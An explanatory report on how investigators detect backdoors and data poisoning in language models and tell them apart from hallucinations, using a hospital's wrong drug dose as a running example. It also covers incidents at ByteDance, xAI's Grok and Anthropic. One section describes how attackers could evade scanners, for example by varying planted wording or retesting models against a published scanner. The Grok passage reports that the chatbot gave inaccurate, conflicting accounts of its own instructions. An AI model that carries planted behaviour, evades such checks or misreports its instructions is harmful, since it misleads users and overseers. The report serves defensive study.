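"Localize-and-Detect", which Sun's team published in October 2026, also compares two models but needs only their answers and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The researchers wanted to detect poisoning triggered by a whole type of task. For example, an attacker might make a model mention Guatemala whenever somebody asks for a short poem. The examiner doesn't know the task or the planted content but has access to the base model, the version before fine-tuning.

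The method begins with a list of 141 tasks, each represented by up to 30 prompts. The base model writes a continuation for each prompt. The software then compares the two models' predictions at every token of that continuation, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2.

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, m is their average, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the base model gives "5" a probability of 90% and "50" a probability of 10%, while the fine-tuned model reverses them. The divergence is then about 0.53 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap.

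Fine-tuning on clean data also changes predictions, so a high average difference doesn't prove poisoning. The software takes the three tasks with the largest differences and collects 90 answers to each from both models. It looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and contains a word that neither the prompts nor the base model's answers explain.

The researchers poisoned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B by adding 10, 30 or 50 bad examples to 1,000 clean ones. The complete method correctly identified the poisoned task in 56 of them, and in 61 of 108 copies of Qwen2.5 7B. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model had developed a tendency to write "make sure" in summaries.

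The low overall rate is partly due to weak attacks. Only 53 of the Llama attacks produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers, and the method correctly reported 45 of those. Attacks that produce the planted content less often can still harm users, but they leave less repetition to detect.

The comparison with the base model prevented most false alarms. Without it, the second stage found poison in 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models when the researchers told it which task to examine, but it also flagged clean models in 96 of 430 checks. Results were worse when the software checked all 141 tasks instead of three, because looking at more answers gave it more chances to mistake harmless habits for poison. It flagged 21 of 30 clean models and correctly reported only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones.

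Access to the weights didn't improve the comparison. Comparing predicted probabilities placed the poisoned task among the top three for 73 of the Llama models, while comparing internal states did so for at most 29. Comparing internal states worked for all 108 only when the researchers also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, which the hospital probably wouldn't have.

The method's reliance on its task list is a larger weakness. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. The method also has trouble detecting planted content that the base model uses anyway. It missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verses, because birds are common in verses. The number 50 is at least as common in answers about drug doses. A false dose for one drug would also fall far below the 60% threshold,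 because it would appear in few answers to a general set of drug questions.

### Asking questions of code models

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeScan, a scanner for examiners who can only ask a model questions and have no reference model. CodeScan examines code-completion models that may have learned to insert security flaws. The examiner names the types of flaw to look for and supplies 20 harmless, unfinished programs for each.

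A language model writes one token after another, so once the first token of a planted passage appears, the rest tends to follow, even without the trigger. CodeScan uses this by going through a vocabulary, adding one token at a time to the 20 programs, and letting the model complete them.

It then compares the structure of the completed code line by line. It ignores differences in names and values, because a planted flaw might use a different file name each time. If one structure clearly dominates, another language model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether it contains the flaw. This check is necessary because harmless code also repeats, such as the lists of months found in many programs.

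The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models: 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion weights, and six larger backdoored models with up to 34 billion. It flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models, and its precision figures imply that it recovered the right flaw in 81. The false-alarm rate on clean models averaged 7.4%, or about two of the 27. A scan took 58 minutes on average.

An earlier scanner that looked for identical wording instead of identical structure wrongly flagged 70% of the clean models. Having GPT-5 mini check every set of completions was nearly as accurate as CodeScan but took about three times as long on average.

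Yan and colleagues also looked for an amount of poison that would make an attack reliable but undetectable to the scanner, and found none. In another test, they planted three differently written versions of the same flaw in one model. CodeScan found two and missed the third, although mixing the versions made two of them much less likely to appear when the trigger was present.

These results are good, but the scanner has two advantages that are rare elsewhere. The examiner chooses the flaws in advance, and another model can recognise them without knowing the developer's intentions. That second model would find it much harder to recognise a flaw that makes a model slowly turn readers against a person or a product.

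Researchers trained models to serve one politician, but only under narrow conditions. Black-box audits caught few of these models, even when the auditors knew which politician it was. Without that knowledge, the auditors could hardly distinguish them from normal models.

This doesn't contradict the success with code, because the code scanner started with information about where to look. It also fits the theoretical result that some backdoors can go undetected through any feasible number of questions, although hiding these loyalties didn't require cryptography.

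### What a capable attacker could do differently

Researchers planted the backdoors in nearly all of these tests, and often the same team also built the detector and chose its threshold. They had to know the right answer for each model to count the misses, but they also tended to choose backdoors that were easy to install and measure. Hughes and colleagues write that they are less worried about their own triggers than about ones that depend on a model recognising its situation, because a few tokens can't describe such a trigger.

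Most of the examiners also knew something about the planted behaviour. In ToxScreen they knew the attacker's goal, and for code models they named the flaws. Even Microsoft's scanner, which is meant to work without such knowledge, used different weights and a different final check for fixed replies than for insecure code. An examiner who didn't know the planted behaviour would have to run several versions and accept the false alarms from each.

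Most of the models tested were small. The largest in Microsoft's tests and in "Localize-and-Detect" had 14 billion weights. ToxScreen included a model with 70 billion weights, but the attacks on it used only add-on adapters. It isn't clear whether larger models would be easier or harder to examine. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's size and its response to partial triggers, but they compared only a few models.

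An attacker who expects an inspection can also try to leave fewer traces. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to stay close to the original model whenever the trigger was absent. The method worked for the negative tone in most models with 1 to 7 billion weights, where the backdoor succeeded about 68% of the time on average. It mostly failed for harmful requests, where the average success rate fell from 39% to 9%, and it badly damaged the 8-billion-weight model.

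Sun and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. When they varied the wording of the planted content, all 12 attacks in one experiment became weaker, and their method still caught the two that remained successful. But in an earlier experiment, rotating among five names for the same thing kept the attack above the 60% threshold while no single name reached it, and the method didn't detect the attack.

A published scanner also lets attackers test their own models before release. In Microsoft's experiments, the scanner found the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B with two random seeds and missed it with a third, although the data and training method were the same. If it misses 12% of such models and each attempt is independent, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to get a model that passes.

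The value of a pass therefore depends on the kind of backdoor the hospital fears. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model contains a fixed-reply backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests. If the scanner catches 88% of them, and the attacker didn't test the model first, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 800. The same scanner found none of 18 cases of poisoning tied to a type of task, so if the chance of that kind was also 1 in 100, it is still about 1 in 100 after a pass.

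## Telling corruption apart from hallucination

Suppose the hospital's model passed Microsoft's scanner, but the assistant still tells the nurse to give 50 milligrams. Unlike someone scanning a finished model, the hospital now has a specific wrong answer to investigate. Staff can repeat or reword the question, or remove parts of the system, and see when the error disappears.

### Asking the same question ten times

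Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect confabulations, starts by repeating the question. Software puts it to the model ten times, changing only the random seed. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "the dose is 50 mg" and "give fifty milligrams" form one group. A second language model makes that judgement. The last step is to calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

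SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of meaning c. Farquhar and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities of the model's tokens or, if a service doesn't provide those, from the share of answers in each group. The two methods perform about equally well.

Suppose the ten answers about a rare drug are 50 milligrams four times, 25 three times, 5 twice and 500 once. The semantic entropy is

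0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.85 bits.

If all ten answers are 50 milligrams, they form one group with a probability of 1, so the entropy is zero. The entropy would also be zero if all ten were 5 milligrams, the correct dose.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method rated a random wrong answer as less certain than a random correct one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, did so 69% of the time. The grouping can also go wrong. In one example, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the software counted this as uncertainty.

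The method is not suited to detecting consistent errors. It would miss a wrong dose whether the model learned it from poisoned pages or from a misprint. An edited weight matrix or an altered drug list could also make the model give the same wrong answer all ten times.

Most newer detectors have the same gap. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* compares the words of an answer with those in other answers from the same model, on the assumption that invented content looks unusual. If the model repeats a falsehood every time, the falsehood doesn't look unusual, so this comparison can miss it.

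*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on seven sets of questions and four models. Depending on the question set, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their sampled answers in a single group, so their standard semantic entropy was zero. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy did no better than chance on four of the seven sets. Nobody had deliberately poisoned these models, so a constant wrong answer is common without tampering, at least on questions like these.

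The 99% figure may be too high, though, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity, which can give nearly identical scores to sentences that differ in a single number. On that set of financial summaries, a variant that kept the small differences scored 0.75 with GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for the standard method. A hospital that repeats a dose question should compare the numbers in the answers.

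Methods based on token probabilities can help when all the answers agree, because a model may repeat an answer while giving its tokens only moderate probability. But in 21% to 56% of the hallucinations where all the answers agreed, the model was more confident than it typically was when it answered correctly. A model would probably be just as confident about a false dose it had learned thoroughly, but this is an inference, because Pawar's team did not test any poisoned models.

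### How planted facts behave

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, come closer to testing it. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen models on statements about 52 subjects and varied the share that was false. With half of the statements false, the models gave the planted answer 27% to 33% of the time. With at least nine in ten false, they gave it more than 55% of the time. Answers that matched neither the true nor the planted version typically stayed between 25% and 35% of the total, so the poison mainly replaced right answers with planted ones and did not make the models vaguer. Churina and colleagues did not measure semantic entropy, but their results suggest that tests for uncertainty would miss much of the damage.

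Poison can also cause errors that look random. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then had the same models play a game in which a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was in a certain group of four cities. A fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities.

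In the game, the planted capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the true capitals. One model, Gemma 2 9B, picked the right city 26.4 points less often, but most of the additional errors were cities other than the planted one, which accounted for only 10.3 of those points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can select Madrid.

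The reverse also happened. In a version with half as much poison, the smallest model still preferred the true capital of some countries when asked directly. Yet those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. A correct answer to the direct question therefore doesn't show that the model is uncorrupted, so our hospital should ask for the dose directly and also ask how many tablets a patient needs or how long a bottle will last.

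### Signs that separate the causes

Six signs can help an investigator, but each has an innocent explanation or can fail to appear after real tampering.

| Sign | What would suggest tampering | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same wrong dose comes back every time | Models repeat misprints and misconceptions too, and planted facts can cause scattered errors |
| Dependence on a phrase or topic | The error needs a certain word, ward or subject | Models know less about some subjects, and one ward may run old software |
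| Earlier checkpoints | An earlier version gives the right dose | Harmless training makes models forget facts, and early poison is in every later checkpoint |
| Other copies | Only this hospital's copy gives the wrong dose | A local typing error looks the same, and a poisoned master copy affects every customer |
| Traceable source | The wrong dose appears in a text that somebody planted | A matching text may not be the cause, and an attacker can delete the original |
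| Beneficiary | Somebody gains from the error | People also profit from errors they did not cause |

An error that disappears when someone rewords the question to test for a trigger may have nothing to do with one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides ordinary errors into those that disappear with rewording and those that recur in any wording. It calls the recurring ones "confabulation", the opposite of Farquhar's usage.

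Chance can also produce an apparent trigger. If a hospital compares 30 wards with the rest, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Staff should repeat the test on the flagged ward with new questions before suspecting a planted trigger.

Developers can use checkpoints to narrow down when a model changed. Churina and colleagues found that a model's preference for the right answer often held steady for a long time and then flipped quickly. When every statement was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps. If a developer saved checkpoints from before and after the flip, the text the model trained on between them is a good place to start looking.

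But a lower score in the newer version is not a sign of poison, as Souly's experiments with clean fine-tuning showed. In Tian and Rizoiu's tests, Qwen3.5 9B lost 4.4 points on a broad knowledge test after learning false capitals, and a copy trained on true capitals lost 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Sudden changes and data drift

Errors can also increase because the world has changed. In data drift, the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data its model learned from. This can happen when a hospital starts using new drugs or treating different patients.

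*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, describes gradual changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones as more likely to be poisoning. Its rationale is that attackers often want large effects quickly, but it gives no measurements of how often this rule is right.

One of its own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would be a sudden change. If the pharmacy's software switched from milligrams to micrograms overnight, doses could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without any attack. But an attacker who changes one dose doesn't need a dramatic effect.

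I would use the rule only to decide where to look. If the answer changed between Monday and Tuesday, staff can check who updated the model, the drug list or the software in that time. If the answers got worse gradually, staff have no specific date to check.

### Software packages that do not exist

Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, an innocent error that can look like an attack. Programmers install ready-made packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker can register the invented name on one of these registries and upload malware under it, a practice known as slopsquatting. The attacker does this without altering the model's data, weights or code.

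In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) checked the package names in 199,840 answers from five models against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist at the time. Spracklen and colleagues, whose prompts Churilov reused, had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. The open model in Churilov's test was no worse than the commercial ones.

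All five models, from four companies, invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that they learned from the same web pages or applied the same naming habits too broadly. The error can therefore be repeatable, be limited to one topic, appear in many copies and benefit someone, even though nobody tampered with the models.

Attackers have not used most of these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were in the registries about six months later, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

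Churilov's list of shared names was online by accident for six months. This did not noticeably increase registrations, although the groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown up.

Checking that a package exists doesn't protect a programmer if an attacker has already registered the name. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the package names invented by small models running on users' own computers already existed on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes of real packages.

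The dates are more informative. If somebody registered a package months after the model first recommended it, the model can't have learned the name from that package. But an attacker could have planted the name in training text before registering the package.

### Investigating the wrong dose

The hospital's first job is to give staff the correct dose. Investigators can then start with the parts that are easiest to check and work back to the training data.

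1. Before anyone restarts or updates the system, staff save the nurse's exact question, the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the model's raw answer, the random seed and other settings, and the versions of all the software. They also make a copy of the model file and calculate its hash. If the raw answer was "5.0" and the screen showed "50", the display software is at fault and the investigation is nearly over.

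2. They replay the question on a separate computer, using a copy of the model whose hash matches a trusted one. They repeat it perhaps 20 times, since small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change an answer even with the same seed. If this copy says 5 and the live system keeps saying 50, the cause is probably the live file, the computer's memory or the serving software. The hash of the live file shows whether it has changed.

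3. If the verified copy also says 50, they remove the retrieved documents and then the system prompt, and put each back separately. Suppose the answer becomes 5 without the documents. The drug list is then the likely source, and its edit history should show whose account made the change. If the answers scatter instead, the model probably never knew the dose and relied on the list.

4. If 50 remains with everything removed, the error is in the model. The supplier can then put the same question to earlier checkpoints and to the base model. With 64 checkpoints in a row, starting in the middle and halving the range each time takes about six tests. This works only if the error stayed in the model once it had appeared.

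5. The developer searches the training text from that period for the false dose and looks at where it came from.

These steps can find where the error entered, but they may not show why. A pharmacist who typed an extra zero and a thief who used the pharmacist's password would leave the same change in the drug list. To tell them apart, the hospital needs login records and an interview with the pharmacist. The order of the steps also matters, because an investigator who starts with the training data could spend weeks looking there for an error that came from the drug list.

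### Tracing an answer to its training data

The last step is the hardest. Ideally, a developer would remove one document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, but nobody can do that for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the existing model. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, explain, the standard formula is

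influence ≈ (1/n) gₐᵀ H⁻¹ gₜ

The gradient gₐ describes how small changes in the weights would affect the loss on the answer under investigation, and gₜ describes the same for one training example. The number of training examples is n. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which affects how far the weights would shift if the example were missing. If we ignore H and n, and the answer's gradient is (2, 0), then a training example with gradient (3, 1) has an influence of 6 and one with gradient (0, 5) has none.

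Hammoudeh and Lowd used influence to decide whether a particular prediction was the target of an attack, the closest anyone has come to the hospital's question. They reasoned that an attacker who can add only a few examples must make each one very influential. A normal prediction has many weak influences and few strong ones. Their method therefore gives each training example the score

(influence − median influence) / spread

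and looks for predictions with an unusual number of high scores. It also corrects for a weakness in earlier methods, which underrated examples that the model had learned well.

In one test, 50 poisoned sentences were hidden among about 67,000 used to train a model to classify text as positive or negative. Given a prediction that the attack had targeted, a detection method identified the poisoned sentences almost perfectly.

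The method was tested only on classifiers, including a language model with 125 million weights, and not on hallucinations. It could also flag a true but rare fact or a misprint on three websites, since either may depend on a handful of training examples.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. It examined pretrained models, so it could show which texts made an answer possible but not why a finished assistant gave it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the training data.

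*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on pretraining data never verified that the highest-scoring texts contained what caused the behaviour. It proposes training one model with the relevant texts and another without them, so that researchers know the right answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever tracing method supports their claim. In a dispute over a patient's injury, the hospital and its supplier should agree on the method before either sees the result.

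#### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, searching for passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The training data for the largest model it covers contains 3.2 billion documents, totalling 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the text in advance, much like entries in a dictionary.

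The tool keeps the longest and least common matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Another language model rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, giving the first document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. These scores measure whether a document is on the right topic. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

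For the nurse's question, the tool would have to find the drug's name and "50 milligrams" in one unbroken passage, since the dose alone appears on many pages. It also keeps only one matching passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, so the passage it shows for a short reply might not include the dose. Poisoned pages that state the same dose in other words would not match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with program code. Renaming the variables stopped the tool from ranking the true source first for longer passages.

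#### Starting from a known attack

Poison forensics tries to trace a harmful output back to the training examples an attacker planted. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes the original method as repeatedly grouping the training examples and discarding groups that seem innocent. The method worked less well when the training data was unbalanced.

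*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeTracer, a newer method for models that complete code. A language model first describes the dangerous behaviour in a faulty piece of code. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 most similar training examples, and the language model decides which of them do the same thing. The researchers usually planted 20 examples among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted examples, while the original poison forensics method missed 17% to 89%.

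In one of these tests, it also flagged 40 clean examples. These were only 0.05% of the clean data, but there were twice as many of them as planted examples, so about two-thirds of the flagged examples were clean. A developer can still read 60 files. After the researchers removed the flagged examples, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time, which is better evidence of a cause than similarity alone.

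However, Gao and colleagues assume from the start that a backdoor caused the faulty code. If a developer gave CodeTracer an ordinary mistake, it could still find training examples with the same mistake, but this wouldn't show that anyone had planted them. False reports from users could also mislead it.

For fine-tuned models, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that can point to individual words in a training document. The researchers tried it on models trained to make factual swaps, such as Korea for Canada. The models made these swaps 78% to 87% of the time, and clean models never did.

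Tracing is easier in a document store because the software can record which passages the model received. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a method, RAGForensics, that missed fewer than 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.7% of the clean ones. The same method missed more than half of the planted examples in most tests when Gao's team tried it on training data for code models. A tool that works well on the hospital's drug list may therefore not work on the model's training data.

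### What a customer can do without the weights

If the hospital rents the assistant over the internet, the hospital can't calculate the model's hash or load an earlier checkpoint. It can still repeat the question and measure semantic entropy, since the simpler form needs only the text of the answers. It can also ask from different wards and accounts, and ask indirectly about tablets or bottles. Token probabilities are useful if the service provides them, though Pawar's team could get the probability of only one candidate for each token from GPT-5.4.

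The hospital may not be able to see the supplier's instructions and documents. If another company sells access to the same underlying model, staff can ask it the same question there. A correct answer would suggest that the supplier's prompt, documents or fine-tuning caused the error. A model from a different developer is a weaker comparison, because models trained on similar web pages can make the same mistakes, as the shared package names show.

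The most useful preparation is a dated record of correct answers. The hospital could choose 200 questions about doses, ask them every week on behalf of several wards, and save the replies. If a dose changes, staff will know to within a week when it happened, and can ask the supplier what it updated, which exact version of the model is running, and whether other customers see the error.

NSA's guidance recommends asking a model's developer to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. That is reasonable, but a developer who has not found the poisoned data can honestly sign the certification.

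### How much the signs add up to

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the signs. Suppose tampering causes 1 in 1,000 of the wrong answers that the hospital investigates, so the odds are 1 to 999. The assistant then gives the same wrong dose ten times in a row. If that happens in 90% of tampering cases and 20% of ordinary errors, it is 4.5 times as likely under tampering. The error also appears only for one ward. If that happens in 40% of tampering cases and 2% of ordinary errors, it is 20 times as likely. The new odds are

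(1 × 4.5 × 20) to 999 = 90 to 999,

which is a probability of about 8%. Two signs that seem quite damning still leave an ordinary cause more than ten times as likely, because ordinary errors were so much more common to begin with.

All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The 20% looks too low, because Pawar's team found constant answers in 39% to 99% of hallucinations. If it were 90%, the ten identical answers would provide no evidence either way, and the probability would be only about 2%. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the signs are independent once the cause is known. Old software on one ward could produce both signs, and the calculation would then count the same evidence twice.

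Better numbers are not available because no published study seems to have directly tested how well investigators or software can tell corruption from hallucination. Such a study would give them a mix of unlabeled wrong answers, some from poisoned models and some ordinary hallucinations, and measure how often they identified the right cause. The hallucination detectors were tested on unpoisoned models, and the forensic tools mostly on attacks that researchers had planted.

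An 8% probability of tampering would not justify accusing the supplier, but it is reason enough to compare hashes, which takes a few minutes. Suppose the live file doesn't match the trusted copy, and neither the hospital nor the supplier can explain the difference. If that result is 30 times as likely with tampering as without it, the odds of tampering become 2,700 to 999, a probability of about 73%.

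## Incidents in deployed systems

In publicly known cases, the first signs of trouble were usually user complaints, strange replies on social media or a training run that kept going wrong. Investigators then had to consider much the same explanations as the hospital did, and their first guess was sometimes wrong.

### Insiders with access

In the summer of 2024, a model in training at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was unstable and fell short of expectations. A machine-learning team could not find the cause, according to a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian, summarised by Wu (2024). Unstable training can have many innocent causes, such as bad data, unsuitable settings and faulty chips.

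ByteDance eventually blamed an intern, a doctoral student on its advertising technology team, and dismissed the student in August. The company alleged that the intern had tampered with the project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). According to Jiemian, the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to insert destructive code into models that colleagues also used. If that is right, inspecting the files would have been more useful than testing the models' answers.

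The public heard about it in October, when messages on the Chinese app WeChat claimed that an intern had sabotaged a large model, affecting more than 8,000 graphics processors and costing tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance responded the next day with a statement that confirmed the interference but called the reports of damage exaggerated (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). The company also said that the intern had no experience with its AI Lab, and that its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected.

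Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported ByteDance's denial of the $10 million damage figure, but the headline gave the figure as fact, so some readers would have missed the correction. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* presented it as a claim that the company rejected.

The actual loss is still unclear. ByteDance had not disclosed it as of an October 2024 fact check by Yicai Global. In November the company sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Legal experts suggested that this sum matched its direct losses, including wasted computing power. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, $1.1 million would pay for 8,000 processors for about three days, and $10 million would pay for 26 days, so the size of the claim isn't enough to determine how many processors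 were involved.

ByteDance's description of the harm also seems to have changed. Yicai paraphrased the company's October statement as saying that the interference had no impact on the project. By November, ByteDance had accused the intern in an internal notice of disrupting a research project's training and wasting significant resources, the South China Morning Post reported in its coverage of the lawsuit. The two accounts may differ only in wording, since much of the detail became public second-hand. Mo and Goh (2024) of Reuters took the allegation of code manipulation from a state-owned newspaper that cited an internal memo, and ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit.

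It is fairly certain that somebody interfered with the training, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing security failure. The case against the intern is harder to assess, because the intern repeatedly denied the accusation, no court ruling seems to have been published, and the news reports give ByteDance's findings but not its evidence.

The other insider case involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The examples in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* include questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the renaming of a streaming service.

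Outsiders quickly suspected that someone had recently changed Grok. The investor Paul Graham compared its replies to the buggy behaviour that follows a software patch. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received an answer about white farmers. In an article carried by Newsday, Golbeck concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and Grok kept making nearly identical points.

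Repeatability is much better evidence of tampering here than in the hospital's case. A learned misconception about South Africa would explain repeated errors in answers about the country, but not why the model brings it up in a conversation about baseball.

Grok gave conflicting accounts of its instructions. When CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the claim, Grok replied that it was not. Elsewhere, it quoted a purported instruction to accept the claim as real. A model's description of its own prompt is generated text and can be wrong, so an investigator needs to see the prompt itself.

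xAI had the prompt, and late on 15 May it gave its explanation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the previous day, an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had got around the company's review process to do so. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

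The technical part of this account is convincing. A changed prompt takes effect immediately, reaches every conversation and stops working as soon as someone removes it, which matches what users saw. But Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that xAI did not say who had made the change, and that Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa. Outsiders have only the company's word that nobody in charge approved it. An approved change would have been an editorial decision, not corruption, but users would have seen the same replies.

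xAI had given a similar explanation in February 2025, when Grok's instructions told it to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. A co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. A working review requirement would have stopped both changes, if both were unauthorised.

Golbeck also thought the May change made the topic come up far more often than intended. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have looked like a bias from the training data and might have stayed in place for months.

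### Faults without an attacker

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. At first, the company found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for engineers to open an investigation, which found three overlapping bugs. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic, describes these bugs. The company also denied that it ever reduces quality because of high demand.

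From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of ordinary requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread its workload made this much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

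The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. One person could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague had no trouble. In the hospital, this could easily look like a planted trigger for one ward.

The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models for a few days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

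The third was the hardest to find. It affected the code that chooses each next token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most likely. This mismatch sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. If a model gave the correct dose, "5", a probability of 95%, losing that token would leave only wrong answers to choose from.

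Engineers had noticed a version of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

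None of these bugs changed the weights, so the hashes of the model files would have matched throughout. Ordinary evaluations also missed them. Suppose Anthropic had run 1,000 test questions through the live service in early August, and Sonnet 4 normally got 800 of them right. About eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all eight answers were wrong, the expected score would have dropped by only about six correct answers, while chance alone typically moves it by about 13.

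The postmortem gives other reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty token doesn't always spoil the final answer. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and together they looked like random deterioration. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problems. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's workload change, because the change was routine.

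Anthropic's findings are the best supported of any case here, but the strength of the evidence varies by model. The engineers confirmed the third bug in Haiku 3.5, wrote a short program that reproduced it, and shared the program with the developers of the TPU software. For Opus 3, they relied on user reports consistent with the bug. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway. The company has since switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, added tests for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

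In August 2026, Grok sent users gibberish, mainly on its Grok Lite website. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and resolved it. Souly's team trained its poisoned models to produce gibberish too, but a bug is the more likely cause here because an attacker would gain little from such an obvious failure. The summary contains no technical details that would let anyone else check.

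The first explanation of an incident can also change. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and Musk initially said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later traced the behaviour to a code update on the night of 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The two explanations are compatible, because a code change can make a model too compliant, but an investigator who stopped at the first would have examined the users' messages and left the faulty code in place.

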